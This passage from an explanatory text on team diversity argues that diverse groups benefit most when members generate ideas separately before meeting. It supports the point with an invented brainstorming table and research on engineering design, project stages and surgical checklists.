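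This is compatible with the evidence that diverse teams are more creative, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. Aggarwal and Woolley compared teams with different mixtures of styles, and the members of every team worked together. Brainstorming researchers compare people who talk with people who work separately, and the two conditions can be equally diverse. An invented example with groups of four shows how both results can be true.

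| Different ideas in 20 minutes | Working separately | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Four people who think alike | 35 | 25 |
| Four people who think differently | 60 | 30 |

The diverse group produces more ideas than the uniform one whether or not its members talk. Talking reduces the number of ideas in both groups, but the diverse group loses more. Its members rarely duplicate one another when they work separately, so almost every idea one of them fails to mention in a meeting is lost to the group. As a result, the diverse group produces only five more ideas than the uniform one in a meeting, compared with 25 more when everyone works separately. The diverse group in a meeting also produces fewer ideas than the four similar people working separately.

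A company that recruits people from many backgrounds and then puts them all in one meeting may therefore lose most of the benefit. It could instead ask everyone to write down ideas first, then meet to combine them or choose among them. Discussion may be more useful at that stage, since someone can point out a flaw or join two incomplete ideas. The number of ideas is only one measure of creativity, and a group with fewer ideas may still have the best one.

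The problem extends beyond listing ideas to engineering design. In *Are You Better Off Alone?*, Gyory, Cagan and Kotovsky (2019) studied engineering teams in the conceptual stage, when they are still deciding what kind of solution to build. Such teams tend to underperform, and the researchers tried to reduce the shortfall by having someone manage the team's process as it worked. Conceptual design is complex and requires something new, so by the standard claim it should suit a diverse team. Even so, a team has to organise its collaboration well before it can benefit from its members' different ways of thinking.

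### One project, several kinds of task

Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy use the changing demands of a project to explain why studies of diversity have conflicting results. In *The Diversity Gap*, they argue that the benefits are clearest for complex, creative problems with several stages, mainly in the stages when people choose a question and think of hypotheses.

A neurologist, a physiotherapist and a psychologist looking for a treatment for chronic pain may each suggest a cause that the others would not have considered. Once they choose a treatment, every hospital in the trial has to give the same dose on the same schedule, because the results would otherwise be hard to compare. The team's differences may become useful again when it interprets the data. Researchers who count the team's hypotheses may find a large benefit from diversity, while those who count departures from the trial protocol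 may find none, or even harm. If they look only at whether the treatment worked, the benefit and harm may cancel out.

This explanation fits the small averages in the meta-analyses, where most measures cover everything a team did in a year. It also fits the brainstorming results, since a project can need different thinkers at a stage when they should work separately. But it is hard to test with existing data. Wallrich and colleagues tested whether diversity helps more when a team needs many ideas than when it has to agree on the best one. They found no significant difference, but most studies described the teams' work too vaguely to tell which of the two it involved.

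Regimented tasks also have stages. Writing the surgical checklist is an open task, on which a surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthetist are likely to think of different dangers. Once it is in use, they may notice different cases that it doesn't cover. A hospital can therefore want different thinkers to write and revise its checklist, even if it wants everyone to follow it the same way.
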